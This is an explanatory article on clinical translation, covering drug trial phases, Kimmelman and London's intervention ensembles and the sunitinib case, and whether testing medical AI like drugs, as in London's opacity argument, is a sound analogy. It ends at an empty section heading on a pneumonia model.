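# Clinical translation as a model for AI systems: intervention ensembles and the limits of the analogy

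## How medicines are tested, and why AI is compared with them

Clinical translation is the process of producing the information that doctors need to use a substance or device for therapeutic effect. Medicine has elaborate methods for doing this, the best known being the randomised trial. Since 2019, several philosophers and medical researchers have proposed these methods as a model for testing artificial intelligence (AI), particularly machine learning systems, which learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The fullest account is *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* by Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), two philosophers at the University of Bristol. Most of the discussion concerns medical software, though they intend their account to cover machine learning generally.

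The comparison starts from the fact that both drugs and medical AI programs can succeed in early tests without helping patients. A drug may bind to its intended protein in a dish but do nothing for people who have the disease, and a program may identify diseased scans in a set of stored images as accurately as a specialist but leave patients no better off. Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2019), in *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, give the example of software that interprets cardiotocographs, the traces of a baby's heartbeat and the mother's contractions during labour. A randomised trial of the software found no improvement in outcomes for mothers or babies. Others had already coined the term "AI chasm" for this gap between accuracy and clinical benefit.

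A drug or an AI system can fail in practice even if its laboratory result was correct. The dose may be too low, or the disease too far advanced. The doctor may already know what the software reports, or learn it too late to act. In *The Structure of Clinical Translation*, Kimmelman and London (2015) write that "drugs alone are not therapeutic agents". They call the combination of drug, dose, timing, patients and precautions an intervention ensemble, and in their view testing a medicine means testing this whole combination.

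### The stages of drug testing

A new drug conventionally goes through a series of steps, each meant to answer a question the previous one left open. Researchers first test the drug on cells and animals in the laboratory to learn whether it affects the disease process and whether it is poisonous at the doses a person would need to take. In the United States, the developer must then apply to the regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), before giving the drug to people.

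In phase 1, a few dozen people take the medicine. They are often healthy volunteers, though in cancer research they are usually patients. The main aim is to find out how much a person can safely take. Researchers commonly raise the dose from one small group to the next until a group receives more than it can tolerate.

Phase 2 tests the drug in patients who have the disease, typically up to a few hundred, to see whether it shows signs of working, at what dose and in whom. The findings can apply to quite a narrow group of patients. For example, Kimmelman and London mention phase 2 studies in which a drug that doctors use against advanced disease is ineffective in patients who have only recently fallen ill.

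In phase 3, researchers test whether patients who receive the most promising version of the treatment do better than patients who do not. This takes hundreds or thousands of people and a lot of time and money. Drugs regularly fail at this stage after encouraging results in phase 2. Kimmelman and London regard some of these failures as unavoidable, because chance strongly affects small studies and produces false successes as well as false failures. Small studies also often omit a comparison group to save money, and the researchers' hopes can then affect how they treat patients and what they notice.

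If the results hold up, the regulator decides whether the benefits justify the risks. Any approval is for a particular use of the drug. The label lists the disease, the dose, the patients who should not take it and the side effects to watch for. A doctor who departs from the label is relying on other evidence or on judgement.

Monitoring continues after approval, partly because trials are too small to reliably detect rare harms. Suppose that a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, and that 3,000 people took it during the trials. The chance that at least one of them had liver failure is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 26 per cent. The trials would probably miss the harm, which would be detected only when far more people took the drug. After approval, doctors also give the drug to people unlike those in the trials, such as younger patients, patients on other medicines, and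 patients who come to the clinic later in the disease.

### What makes a trial a fair comparison

Most phase 3 trials are randomised controlled trials (RCTs), which assign participants by chance to either the treatment or a comparator, such as a placebo (a dummy treatment) or the best existing drug. The choice of comparator matters because a new drug can work better than a placebo and still be worse than the existing drug.

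Trials assign treatments at random because doctors, if they chose who got the new drug, might choose the younger or healthier patients, who would have done better anyway. Genin and Grote (2021) explain in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI* that random assignment makes the factors that already influence a patient's prospects, such as age or severity of disease, statistically independent of which treatment the patient gets. In any one trial the groups may still differ by chance, especially if they are small, but the method does not systematically favour either treatment.

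Randomisation only protects against differences between the groups at the start of a trial. If doctors know which patients are on the placebo, they may prescribe them something extra out of sympathy. The placebo group then does better than it should, and the trial understates the drug's effect. Blinding guards against this by keeping patients, doctors or both from knowing who is receiving what. This is fairly easy with tablets, because a placebo can look just like the drug, but much harder when the treatment is advice on a doctor's screen.

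A trial also has to measure an outcome, ideally one that patients care about, such as whether they live longer or can walk again. Such outcomes can take years to appear, so early studies tend to use a surrogate endpoint, a quickly measured outcome that stands in for the one that matters, such as blood pressure for strokes. Surrogates can mislead badly. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the 1980s, drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack increased deaths. Kimmelman and London note the milder and more common problem that surrogates often make a treatment look more useful than it is.

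A drug can have high efficacy but fairly low effectiveness. Efficacy is its benefit under the controlled conditions of a trial, where staff check that patients take their tablets and the protocol excludes people with complicating illnesses. Effectiveness is its benefit in ordinary practice, where patients forget doses and often have several other conditions.

All of these terms apply fairly easily to software. *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, an earlier draft of Ratti and Zuchowski's 2026 paper, describes a breast screening trial modelled closely on drug trials. The trial randomly assigned 80,033 women to have their mammograms read either by two people or by one person and an AI system. The pair of human readers is the comparator. The early results covered the number of cancers found and the readers' workload, while measuring the longer-term effects on the women's health required further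 years of follow-up.

### How developers train and test a model

The draft also uses a machine learning example, a deep neural network that sorts magnetic resonance scans into cancerous and non-cancerous. The network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train it on scans already labelled with the right answer. For each scan, a formula called a loss function measures how far the network's output is from the label, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that distance. After many rounds, the outputs agree well with the labels. The developers never specify what a tumour looks like, and the finished weights do not show them which features of a scan the network uses.

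A network with enough weights can do well on its training scans by, in effect, memorising them. Developers therefore set aside some of the data before training and test the finished model on these held-out cases. A claim that a model is accurate usually means that it did well on this test.

Accuracy itself needs several numbers. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model flags, so a sensitivity of 90 per cent means that it catches nine cancers in ten. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly leaves alone. A doctor with a flagged scan in hand wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that this patient is ill, and that is the positive predictive value. (The negative predictive value is the corresponding chance that a patient whom the model clears is healthy.)

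The predictive values depend on how common the disease is. Suppose a model with 90 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity is tested on 1,000 scans, half of which show cancer. It flags 450 of the 500 cancers and wrongly flags 50 of the 500 healthy scans, so 90 per cent of its alarms are right. The same model is then used in a screening clinic where 10 people in 1,000 have cancer. It flags 9 of the 10, but also 99 of the 990 healthy people, so only 9 of its 108 alarms, or about 8 per cent, are right.

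Most models produce a score, so their sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold somebody chooses for raising an alarm. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. Many papers instead report the "area under the curve", which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one. Kelly and colleagues doubt that this is the best guide to clinical use, and point out that many clinicians find it hard to interpret. The same threshold may also give different results on different datasets. They cite a study of software for detecting abnormal chest X-rays in which specificity, at one fixed threshold, ranged from 0.566 to 1.000 across five independent datasets. At the lowest specificity, the software raised a false alarm on more than four in ten normal X-rays.

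One cause of such trouble is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is given in use. Ratti and Zuchowski take an example from the philosophers Timo Freiesleben and Thomas Grote, in which a model learns to recognise COVID-19 from cough, fever and loss of smell, but the virus then mutates and those symptoms become less typical. A model can also cause distribution shift. Kelly and colleagues observe that if doctors act on a model's warnings, their practice changes, and later patients no longer resemble those in the training data.

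Another cause is the shortcut, an association that helps a model on its training data but is unrelated to the task. One model was more likely to classify a skin lesion as malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because rulers tended to accompany cancers in its data. Another, built to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, had learned to associate the disease with portable X-ray machines. Testing on held-out data does not expose these errors if the images come from the same hospitals, because the same associations hold there. The obvious check is external validation, which means testing on data from institutions that supplied no training data. A review that Kelly and colleagues cite found that only 6 per cent of 516 studies of AI for medical imaging had done this.

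Even a model that passes an external check has so far classified only old images. Genin and Grote describe the standard study, in which developers measure a network's accuracy on a benchmark dataset and then ask clinicians to classify the same images. If the network does as well as the clinicians, the developers consider it validated. Genin and Grote collect several criticisms of this design. The clinicians see the image without the patient or the medical record they would normally have. The studies also use few clinicians, with a median of four. And the comparison is irrelevant if the software will advise doctors rather than replace them.

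Critics of the standard study object that it measures a surrogate endpoint, as some drug trials do, because it tests diagnostic accuracy rather than patients' health. Software that helps doctors find more tiny growths in the bowel may prevent cancers, but it may also lead to unnecessary surgery. More accurate readings of the same images cannot show which of these happens, so the critics usually call for randomised trials.

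### Who has drawn the comparison

Ratti and Zuchowski trace the parallel to a 2019 article by Alex John London, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on drugs. London argued that doctors already rely on treatments they do not understand, provided that good trials support them, and could treat opaque software the same way. In 2021, Genin and Grote examined the problems peculiar to randomised trials of AI. Ratti and Zuchowski cite *What Can AI Learn from Medicine?* (2023), by the philosopher Federica Russo, as drawing the same parallel, and Melissa McCradden and colleagues took up the comparison for AI in health care that year. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) describes the underlying idea as a consistency argument: machine learning models should meet the evidential standards that apply to other medical interventions. In 2026, Ratti and Zuchowski complained that the comparison had remained a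 "fascinating suggestion" and set out to turn it into a method.

Discussions of the comparison tend to conflate three questions: whether machine learning systems resemble drugs in the respects that matter for testing, what developers and hospitals should do if they accept the comparison, and whether doing it brings useful tools to patients and keeps bad ones out. Answering one does not settle the others. Genin and Grote find that the usual reason for randomising carries over to AI fairly straightforwardly, but that reason is to compare groups of patients fairly, which does not depend on whether the treatment is a drug. A hospital could therefore have good reason to run a randomised trial of software that resembled a drug in no interesting way. Software that closely resembled drugs could also fail in ways that a trial on the medical pattern would miss, and only experience with real tools can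 show how often that happens.

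## What clinical translation produces: the intervention ensemble

Kimmelman and London think the main product of clinical translation is information. A hospital that received a new molecule without the rest of its intervention ensemble could not safely use it. They therefore think it is wrong to describe drug development, as people often do, as a pipeline in which most molecules drop out and the few that remain are the product. The pipeline picture implies that every failed drug is a loss, and that a more efficient system would have fewer failures and finish sooner.

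Kimmelman (2012) had worked out much of this three years earlier in *A theoretical framework for early human studies*, while examining the purpose of a treatment's first trials in people.

### What goes into an ensemble

An ensemble consists of materials (the drug and any other treatment that must accompany it), practices (such as the dose, the schedule, diagnostic tests and the management of side effects) and constraints on who should receive the drug. Each way an ensemble can vary is a dimension. Kimmelman sorts the dimensions by whether they concern the treatment, the patient population or the outcome. His entries for belimumab, a drug for lupus (a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues), illustrate how much has to be settled for a single drug.

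| Group | Dimension | Value for belimumab |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Dose | 10 mg per kg of body weight |
| Treatment | Schedule | Three doses at two-week intervals, then one every four weeks |
| Treatment | Route | Infusion into a vein |
| Treatment | Co-intervention | Standard care |
| Treatment | Risk mitigation | Monitoring for hypersensitivity |
| Population | Diagnostic criteria | Antinuclear antibodies at a titre of at least 1:80, antibodies to double-stranded DNA, or both |
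| Population | Contraindication | An earlier severe allergic reaction to belimumab |
| Population | Indication | Active systemic lupus erythematosus |
| Population | Age | Adults, except the elderly |
| Outcome | Endpoint | SLE responder index, a measure of response in lupus |
| Outcome | Duration | One year |

Some of these values came from a failed trial. The first phase 2 trial of belimumab missed both of its main endpoints. A re-analysis then found that some patients, those with dysfunctional B cells (which make antibodies), had improved on a different measure, the responder index in the table. Choosing a subgroup and a new measure after seeing the results can easily produce a chance finding, so this one needed a fresh test. The developer, Human Genome Sciences, ran two phase 3 trials of the same molecule, enrolling only patients of this kind and using the new measure as the main endpoint.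 Both succeeded, and the FDA approved the drug.

In other cases, a drug needs to be combined with others. Telaprevir stops the hepatitis C virus from replicating. In the first trials, a dose of 750 mg reduced the amount of virus in patients' blood, but in most patients the virus quickly came back. A small trial then combined telaprevir with the two standard treatments, peginterferon and ribavirin, and the response lasted. Researchers still had to find out how long patients needed each drug and whether they could leave one out. Phase 2 studies tried several variations and supported using all three, and the combination succeeded in phase 3.

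A drug's label effectively describes its ensemble. The label for the cancer drug sunitinib, Pfizer's *SUTENT- sunitinib malate capsule*, includes instructions to check blood glucose regularly and to withhold the drug for at least three weeks before elective surgery.

### What researchers do not know at the start

Kimmelman borrows a distinction from decision science between risk and ignorance. A roulette player faces risk, knowing the possible results and the probability of each. Researchers about to give a drug to people for the first time are closer to ignorance. They may not know which side effects to expect or which aspects of the disease might respond, and they often cannot put reasonable bounds on the probabilities of the outcomes they do expect.

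They also don't know what Kimmelman calls the operation dimensions, the things doctors have to get right for the drug to work. Researchers know in advance that dose will be one of these, even if they don't know the right dose. They discover other dimensions only during the trials. If a drug unexpectedly damages the heart, for example, they may learn that heart monitoring has to be part of the ensemble.

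Early trials are meant to turn this ignorance into risk. One aim is to find a combination of values that gives patients a reasonable chance of benefit with acceptable toxicity. Kimmelman and London describe this as a search for approximately optimal values. In his earlier version, Kimmelman asks only that small studies produce at least one ensemble that deserves a large trial, since they often lack the statistical power to identify the best values.

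The other aim is to find the boundary values beyond which the ensemble stops being useful. Suppose a drug protects the brain best if patients receive it within three hours of a stroke. Many patients reach hospital later than that. If nobody knows when the drug stops working, a large trial may admit patients who arrive too late to benefit, and their results will dilute the drug's measured effect. Researchers could admit only patients who can be treated within three hours, but that trial would be expensive and unlike ordinary practice. Even if the drug were approved, a doctor whose patient arrived after five hours would have little evidence for deciding whether to give it.

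Kimmelman illustrates the search with a figure that follows a single dimension, such as dose, across two thresholds. Above the ethical threshold, researchers have good reason to believe that what they will learn justifies the burdens and risks to the volunteers. The target effect threshold marks the point at which the drug does what they are looking for. The search has four steps:

- **A.** The researchers start with a dose that clears the ethical threshold. A dose too low to teach them anything would burden the volunteers for nothing.
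- **B.** They raise the dose until they cross the target effect threshold, which gives them the lower boundary.
- **C.** They go on raising the dose through the useful range, even though they already have a dose that works.
- **D.** They cross the target effect threshold a second time, on the way out of the useful range. Once they have solid grounds for believing this, they stop, well before the risks exceed what the knowledge is worth.

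The volunteers at step D bear much heavier burdens or risks than the others. Suppose 10 mg of a drug does nothing, 20 mg and 40 mg shrink tumours, and 80 mg makes patients seriously ill. The people who took 10 mg and 80 mg got nothing useful from the drug, but without them nobody would know where the useful range began and ended.

This makes early trials hard to defend as a form of treatment. Kimmelman argues that the knowledge gained has to justify the risks of phase 1. Some commentators appeal instead to the chance that participants will benefit, particularly if they are desperately ill. He rejects this defence because a properly run series of trials will give some people too low or too high a dose, and he considers it unjust to benefit one patient by harming another.

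Researchers do not know beforehand who will be harmed, so each volunteer may still be taking a reasonable gamble, but the odds in cancer research give this argument only limited support. Kimmelman and London cite figures for phase 1 trials of single cancer drugs in which 3.8 per cent of patients responded and 0.54 per cent died. Even when a tumour shrinks, the patient may not live longer.

Kimmelman does not think researchers must find every boundary. If a drug is very safe and cheap, it may not matter much where its benefits end. If the benefits are likely to drop sharply outside the known range, it may be unethical to give anyone a dose outside it.

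### Exploration and confirmation

A given drug could be part of a practically unlimited number of ensembles, and few of them, if any, will be useful. Kimmelman and London describe a division of labour that makes the search manageable. In exploratory studies, typically in phases 1 and 2, researchers try many ensembles on a few patients each. In confirmatory trials, typically in phase 3, they test one fully specified ensemble on many patients. This saves money and limits the number of people who receive useless treatments. But exploratory studies also lead to mistakes, some of which researchers discover only in the expensive confirmatory trials.

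A made-up example shows roughly how many failures to expect. Suppose researchers explore 100 candidate ensembles, of which 10 are useful. Their early studies detect 80 per cent of the useful ones, so 8 advance and 2 are lost. The studies also wrongly pass 10 per cent of the 90 useless ones, so 9 of those advance too. Seventeen ensembles enter confirmatory trials. Even if these trials are perfect, 9 of the 17, or about 53 per cent, will fail, although nobody ran a bad study. Kimmelman and London give a similar example with different error rates and also arrive at about half.

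The proportion depends heavily on how many of the candidates were useful. If only 2 of the 100 were, the same early studies would on average pass 1.6 useful ensembles and 9.8 useless ones, and 86 per cent of the confirmatory trials would fail. London and Kimmelman, in *Why clinical translation cannot succeed without failure* (2015), argue that this is usual for poorly understood diseases, where most promising early results turn out to be false. About 90 of every 100 drugs that enter clinical development never win approval, but that figure covers failures at every stage, so it isn't directly comparable with the percentages above.

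Developers could demand stronger evidence before starting phase 3, but unless they also made their early studies larger, they would miss more useful treatments. Burt, Button and colleagues (2017), in *The Burden of the “False‐Negatives” in Clinical Development*, point out that such mistakes are hard to study, because developers usually stop testing a treatment that appears not to work. In their simulation, raising the power of phase 2 trials (the chance of detecting a real effect) from 50 to 80 per cent increased productivity by 60.4 per cent on average. This suggests that developers may be spending too little on early trials, which somewhat conflicts with the case for keeping them small and cheap.

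Even useful treatments tend to look less impressive in later trials, a pattern statisticians call the winner's curse. This happens because developers pursue the treatments with the largest early effects, and some of those effects were large partly by luck.

London and Kimmelman also give an ethical reason to expect failures. Doctors may enrol seriously ill patients in a randomised trial only if experts are genuinely uncertain which treatment is better, a condition called clinical equipoise. If their uncertainty reflects the evidence accurately, new treatments should lose to standard ones about as often as they beat them. London and Kimmelman cite studies that found roughly this pattern. If new treatments nearly always won, that would suggest researchers were assigning patients to treatments they had good reason to think inferior.

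Starting a confirmatory trial too early is still a mistake. If researchers have not explored the important dimensions, a negative result rules out one ensemble but provides very little information about the others. Kimmelman describes a gene therapy for Parkinson's disease whose phase 1 trial varied only the dose, and by only one step. The randomised trial that followed missed its primary endpoint. The investigators then suggested that 12 months might have been too short for a response to emerge, and that treating an additional part of the brain might have worked better. It was unclear whether to give up on the therapy or redesign it.

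Even after a drug is approved, doctors may not know whether a lower dose would work as well with fewer side effects, or whether they could give the drug earlier in the disease. Kimmelman predicts that developers who do not map the boundaries early will need more phase 3 trials, and that health systems will then use their drugs less efficiently. He presents these predictions as hypotheses for others to test. He also admits that his framework is idealised and offers little guidance to a company that can afford only one phase 1 trial.

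### The case of sunitinib

Kimmelman and London apply their account to sunitinib, which they picked at random from the cancer drugs that entered clinical development between 2000 and 2003 and later obtained a licence. The random choice makes it less likely that they picked a convenient example. But sunitinib succeeded, and the account might look different if applied to a drug that never obtained a licence.

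Sugen, a company founded in 1991, was looking for drugs to block tyrosine kinases, a class of enzymes involved in several cancers. Two of its compounds failed in clinical development, one as late as phase 3. The company used what it had learned from them to make sunitinib, a closely related compound with better pharmacological properties. In laboratory studies, sunitinib was active against leukaemia, melanoma and cancers of the kidney, bowel and breast. The researchers knew that it might damage the bone marrow and adrenal glands, but not what dose to give, how long patients could take it or which cancers would respond.

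Two phase 1 trials answered many of these questions. In one, patients with acute myelogenous leukaemia suffered toxic effects at high doses and had no sustained responses. The other enrolled patients with various solid tumours. Six responded, all with renal cell carcinoma (a kidney cancer), gastrointestinal stromal tumour (a cancer of the digestive tract) or neuroendocrine tumours. Patients with breast and bowel cancer did not respond. The six who did also had life-threatening side effects. Some tumours collapsed so quickly that fistulas (abnormal passages in the tissue) formed. According to Kimmelman and London, the two trials clarified at least four dimensions (type of cancer, dose, schedule and risk management) and established boundaries for dose and schedule.

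Pfizer, which had bought Sugen, started dozens of phase 2 trials of sunitinib. The response rate in kidney cancer was high, at 45 per cent, according to the review *State-of-the-art treatment of metastatic renal cell carcinoma*. The FDA gave the drug accelerated approval for kidney cancer and gastrointestinal stromal tumour, and large randomised trials later confirmed the benefit in both. The kidney cancer trial compared sunitinib with an older drug, interferon, in 750 patients. *First-line therapy with sunitinib in advanced renal cell carcinoma* reports that patients on sunitinib typically went 11 months before their disease progressed, compared with 5 months on interferon.

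The first published response rates from this trial were 31 per cent with sunitinib and 6 per cent with interferon, and a later analysis found 39 and 8 per cent. Both sunitinib figures are below the 45 per cent seen in phase 2, as expected from the winner's curse. But the comparison is not exact, because the phase 3 patients were receiving their first treatment, while in the phase 2 patients another treatment had already failed.

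*Recent advances on anti-angiogenesis receptor tyrosine kinase inhibitors in cancer therapy* reports that only 7 per cent of patients with gastrointestinal stromal tumour responded to sunitinib, but that the drug delayed progression from 6.4 weeks to 27.3. *Targeted Cancer Therapy* summarises a trial in pancreatic neuroendocrine tumours, where patients on sunitinib went 11.4 months without progression, against 5.5 on placebo. The FDA approved sunitinib for these tumours in 2011. All three approvals were therefore for types of cancer that had responded in phase 1.

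The search for further uses went much less well. In phase 2 trials of sunitinib alone against cancers that had not responded in phase 1, the response rate was 4.6 per cent, little better than the 3.8 per cent typical of phase 1 cancer trials. The death rate was 1.6 per cent, about three times the rate typical of phase 1. In breast and bowel cancer, it took several large confirmatory trials for developers to accept that the drug was not useful. *Targeted Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* describes a similar outcome in liver cancer. Two small phase 2 trials produced one partial response each, and one of them recorded four deaths. A phase 3 trial comparing sunitinib with another drug, sorafenib, stopped early because sunitinib caused more serious side effects and did not work as well.

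Kimmelman and London conclude that developers found roughly optimal ensembles in a few early studies, and that many of the failures taught doctors where not to use the drug. But they say developers may also have tested too many cancers and combinations, and they suspect that the large markets for breast and bowel cancer drugs influenced the decision to start confirmatory trials.

Later evidence makes the second half of the verdict look stronger. *Benefit, Risk, and Outcomes in Drug Development* (2015), a systematic review, collected 103 publications on sunitinib given alone, covering 9,092 patients and 32 types of cancer. Ninety-eight patients died from the drug's toxic effects. The balance of risk and benefit worsened over time, and almost no trials succeeded after researchers found the first cancers that responded. A review of sorafenib, *Inefficiencies and Patient Burdens in the Development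 of the Targeted Cancer Drug Sorafenib*, found the same early success followed by sharply diminishing returns, though the balance of risk and benefit stayed fairly stable.

The approved ensemble itself could also be improved. Patients normally take sunitinib for four weeks and then stop for two. *A 2/1 Sunitinib Dosing Schedule Provides Superior Antitumor Effectiveness and Less Toxicity* pooled studies that compared this with two weeks on and one week off, and concluded that the shorter cycle worked better and was less toxic. Both schedules keep patients on the drug for the same proportion of the time. Developers were trying sunitinib on one new cancer after another, but they had apparently not found the best way to give it to the patients it was already helping.

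### The part played by theory

Developers kept trying sunitinib in bowel cancer after it failed there in phase 1 because they had a theoretical reason to think it would work. Sunitinib interferes with the growth of the blood vessels that feed tumours, and bevacizumab, which does the same, worked against bowel cancer. However, nobody ever found an ensemble in which sunitinib worked against the disease.

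Kimmelman and London replace the pipeline with a web because of theories like this. In their diagram, one set of arrows leads from exploratory trials through confirmatory trials to practice, much as in a pipeline. Another set, with thicker arrows for stronger evidence, shows information passing through theories of pharmacology (how drugs work) and pathophysiology (how diseases work). Researchers use the theories to choose which dimensions to explore, and doctors use them to adapt a treatment to a patient unlike those in the trials. People then revise the theories based on the results of trials and, occasionally, of ordinary care.

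The use of sunitinib in thyroid cancer shows how information can move from practice back into research. Laboratory work had shown that the drug blocks a protein involved in some thyroid cancers, and patients in sunitinib trials had suffered thyroid damage. In late 2005, doctors in Ireland reasoned that this side effect might be useful and gave sunitinib to a patient whose thyroid cancer had resisted other treatment. The patient responded, a second report followed, and by July 2007 phase 2 trials were enrolling patients. The response rate in cancers that had not responded in phase 1 was 4.6 per cent, but would have been 2.6 per cent without the thyroid trials.

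A theory can also discourage people from looking for a boundary. Cetuximab is an antibody that blocks a receptor called EGFR. Its developers assumed that it would help only patients whose tumours carried the receptor, and they enrolled only such patients in the bowel cancer trials before licensing. The drug reached the market in 2004. A later look at the phase 2 results showed no consistent relationship between the amount of receptor and the response. Some hospitals began giving cetuximab to patients whose tumours lacked the receptor, contrary to the label, and a review of their records found that these patients responded too. Kimmelman considers the original theory reasonable but objects that the developers never tested it, so doctors and health systems had to find the limits of a very expensive drug themselves.

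Doctors often have to make such judgements. The two papers from 2015 cite estimates that between a third and a half of cancer drug prescriptions are off-label, or outside the approved use. Negative results should help doctors decide, but many are never published. London and Kimmelman cite a study which found that researchers had published the results of only 37 per cent of trials of drugs that reached phase 3 but were never licensed. Even published failures may have little influence. Later trials and reviews of sunitinib almost never cited the negative trials.

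### Licensing a drug on evidence of safety alone

People who are dying may not have time to wait for a confirmatory trial. In 2012 Andrew von Eschenbach, a former head of the FDA, argued that the agency should approve drugs once they had been shown to be safe, and use studies of patients after approval to find out whether they work. Andy Grove, a founder of Intel, similarly proposed putting the outcomes of all patients into databases and analysing them, much as online retailers analyse their customers, to learn which patients a drug helps. The case for faster access has some force because trials are slow and leave out many of the people who will eventually take the drug, and a patient with no other options may reasonably accept a risk that others would not.

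Kimmelman and London reply that licensing a drug straight after safety testing "looks like a category error". Regulators approve an ensemble, and at the end of phase 1 only a rough outline of many possible ensembles exists. Sunitinib at that stage looked promising for several cancers it turned out not to help, including breast and bowel cancer. If it had gone on sale then, far more patients would probably have taken it in useless or harmful ways than the trials required.

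An advocate of early licensing could accept this and say that doctors would discover the useful ensembles after approval. So the disagreement is largely about whether ordinary care is a good place to search for them. Kimmelman and London doubt it, because health systems lack the budget and organisation to collect reliable evidence, and companies have much less reason to run trials once they can sell the drug. London and Kimmelman add that early licensing discourages patients from joining trials. The costs and risks of the search would then fall on health systems and a much larger group of patients.

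These are facts about how health care is organised, and they could change. Grove's proposal would be harder to dismiss if hospitals recorded treatments and outcomes reliably and assigned some treatments at random. Kimmelman and London themselves leave open how much of the work should take place in formal trials and how much after approval.

The amount of exploration needed also varies from drug to drug. Imatinib and trastuzumab obtained licences after very few trials, because researchers understood the diseases well enough to select patients by a molecular marker. The United States approved ceritinib, a lung cancer drug, after a single phase 1 study. London and Kimmelman cite this approval as a warning, because large early effects tend to shrink and researchers still had little information about the best dose. A good theory can shorten the search, but it is hard to know beforehand that the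 theory is good, as the developers of cetuximab found.

A mistaken theory can also be dangerous. Some researchers have proposed letting doctors and patients choose phase 1 doses by their best guess, arguing that most antibodies end up in a similar dose range. Kimmelman and London cite TGN1412, an antibody that caused life-threatening reactions in six healthy volunteers at one five-hundredth of the dose that produced effects in other primates.

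The federal Right to Try law of 2018 opened another route to early access in the United States by letting patients with life-threatening illnesses seek certain unapproved drugs that have passed phase 1. Kiely (2026), in *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim*, found no evidence for President Trump's claim that the law has saved thousands of lives, and researchers who study access to experimental drugs called the claim a great exaggeration. Since July 2026, Montana has gone further by letting companies offer experimental treatments to patients who are not terminally ill, and a first drug had been approved under the scheme by September, according to MATR's *First experimental drug approved under Montana’s new, controversial right-to-try law* (2026).

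Neither law declares that a drug works, so accusing them of a category error is not quite right. The practical objection still holds, because patients who take an unproven drug outside a trial face the risks of exploration, often without adding much to what doctors know.

### Failure as a useful result

Kimmelman and London present failed trials as unavoidable losses that medicine should learn from. In a commentary published alongside their paper, titled *Translational Research May Be Most Successful When It Fails* (2015), the epidemiologist John Ioannidis went further and argued that failures are probably the most useful thing translational research produces at present. A negative trial can show that a whole line of laboratory work should be abandoned, or that doctors should use an established treatment less or not at all. In his view, some fields keep getting funded mostly out of inertia,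 because grant reviewers do not want to admit that their own work is uninformative.

It is unclear how to measure whether failures are more useful than successes, and Ioannidis's claim applies only to well-conducted studies. According to a 2009 estimate, about 85 per cent of investment in biomedical research is wasted. Some scientists defended this figure by saying that breakthroughs require many failures. In a blog post that borrows Ioannidis's title, *Translational research may be most successful when it fails* (2015), the neurologist Ulrich Dirnagl objects that this confuses waste with failure. He considers a trial wasted if it is badly designed or nobody can read it, but not if it soundly tests a reasonable hypothesis and the drug turns out not to work. By this standard, some of the later sunitinib trials were wasteful because they repeated negative studies that researchers could have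 consulted.

Ioannidis also doubted that information about one company's drug, or even all of its drugs, could complete an intervention ensemble. Most diseases already have many other treatments, supported by varying amounts of evidence, and a doctor has to choose among them. The liver cancer trial, for example, tested whether patients did as well on sunitinib as on sorafenib. A drug's useful range can therefore shrink when a better treatment appears, even if the drug itself hasn't changed.

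## The argument from opacity: testing without understanding

Doctors can have good evidence that a treatment works without knowing why it works. In a 2019 article, London used this fact to defend opaque machine learning systems against the view that doctors should not rely on a program that cannot give reasons for its advice, however accurate it is. The computer scientist William Swartout stated a version of that view in 1983. He thought that a program giving medical advice should be able to tell a physician, as an expert could, whether it had considered some factor and how much a particular finding mattered.

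London thinks this demand is reasonable in structural engineering. Engineers know the properties of their materials and can calculate how a bridge will behave under load, so they can explain and justify each decision. Medical knowledge is much less complete. London cites Aristotle's observation that people with long experience and no theory often get better results than people who know only the theory.

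In numbered form, his argument runs as follows:

1. Much accepted medical practice is atheoretical, associationist and opaque.
2. Careful empirical testing can justify it all the same, and is often a better guide than the theories meant to explain it.
3. The most powerful machine learning systems are also atheoretical, associationist and opaque.
4. Practices that share these features should meet the same standard of evidence.
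5. So testing, rather than explanation, should be the main condition for using machine learning in medicine.

London does not state the fourth step outright, but without it, nothing about software follows from the facts about medicine. The three features also mean slightly different things in the two fields.

| Feature | In medicine | In machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Atheoretical | Doctors know from trials or experience that a treatment helps, but cannot derive this from a theory of the disease | Developers do not give the system a theory of the disease, and it learns from examples instead |
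| Associationist | Doctors link a treatment or a patient's characteristics to an outcome without knowing the causal steps between them | The system links inputs to outputs through regularities in data, which may not reflect causes |
| Opaque | Nobody can say how the treatment produces its effect, or exactly how an experienced doctor reached a judgement | Nobody can usefully follow how the weights turn one patient's data into an output |

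For example, London mentions a program that predicted which patients would return to hospital. It associated a negative cocaine test with a higher chance of return. A doctor cannot learn from this association what to change to keep the patient well.

London wants developers to test a system on several stored datasets and look for the conditions in which its accuracy breaks down. They should then compare it with existing care in prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, and measure outcomes that matter clinically. He also thinks regulators should limit each system to the tasks for which it has passed such tests, much as they approve a drug for particular diseases.

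### Where theory misled doctors

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and how it works is still uncertain. In both cases, demanding an explanation first would have denied patients a useful drug.

London's other examples are treatments that had a plausible explanation but turned out to be harmful or useless. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of trials showed that this was false. Doctors also gave women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy, followed by a transplant of their own bone marrow, because of a mistaken theory of how the drugs acted. In the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial, people at high risk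 of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A that researchers hoped would protect them. The investigators stopped the trial early because people taking the supplements were developing lung cancer and dying at higher rates than the comparison group.

London also points to how often new drugs fail, including about half of those that reach phase 3. These failures show that theory cannot replace testing, but not that it contributes little. Suppose one in 100 compounds chosen at random would make a useful drug, and a good theory raises this to one in ten. The theory would make the search ten times more productive, even though 90 per cent of the candidates would still fail.

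### The pneumonia model and the patients with asthma

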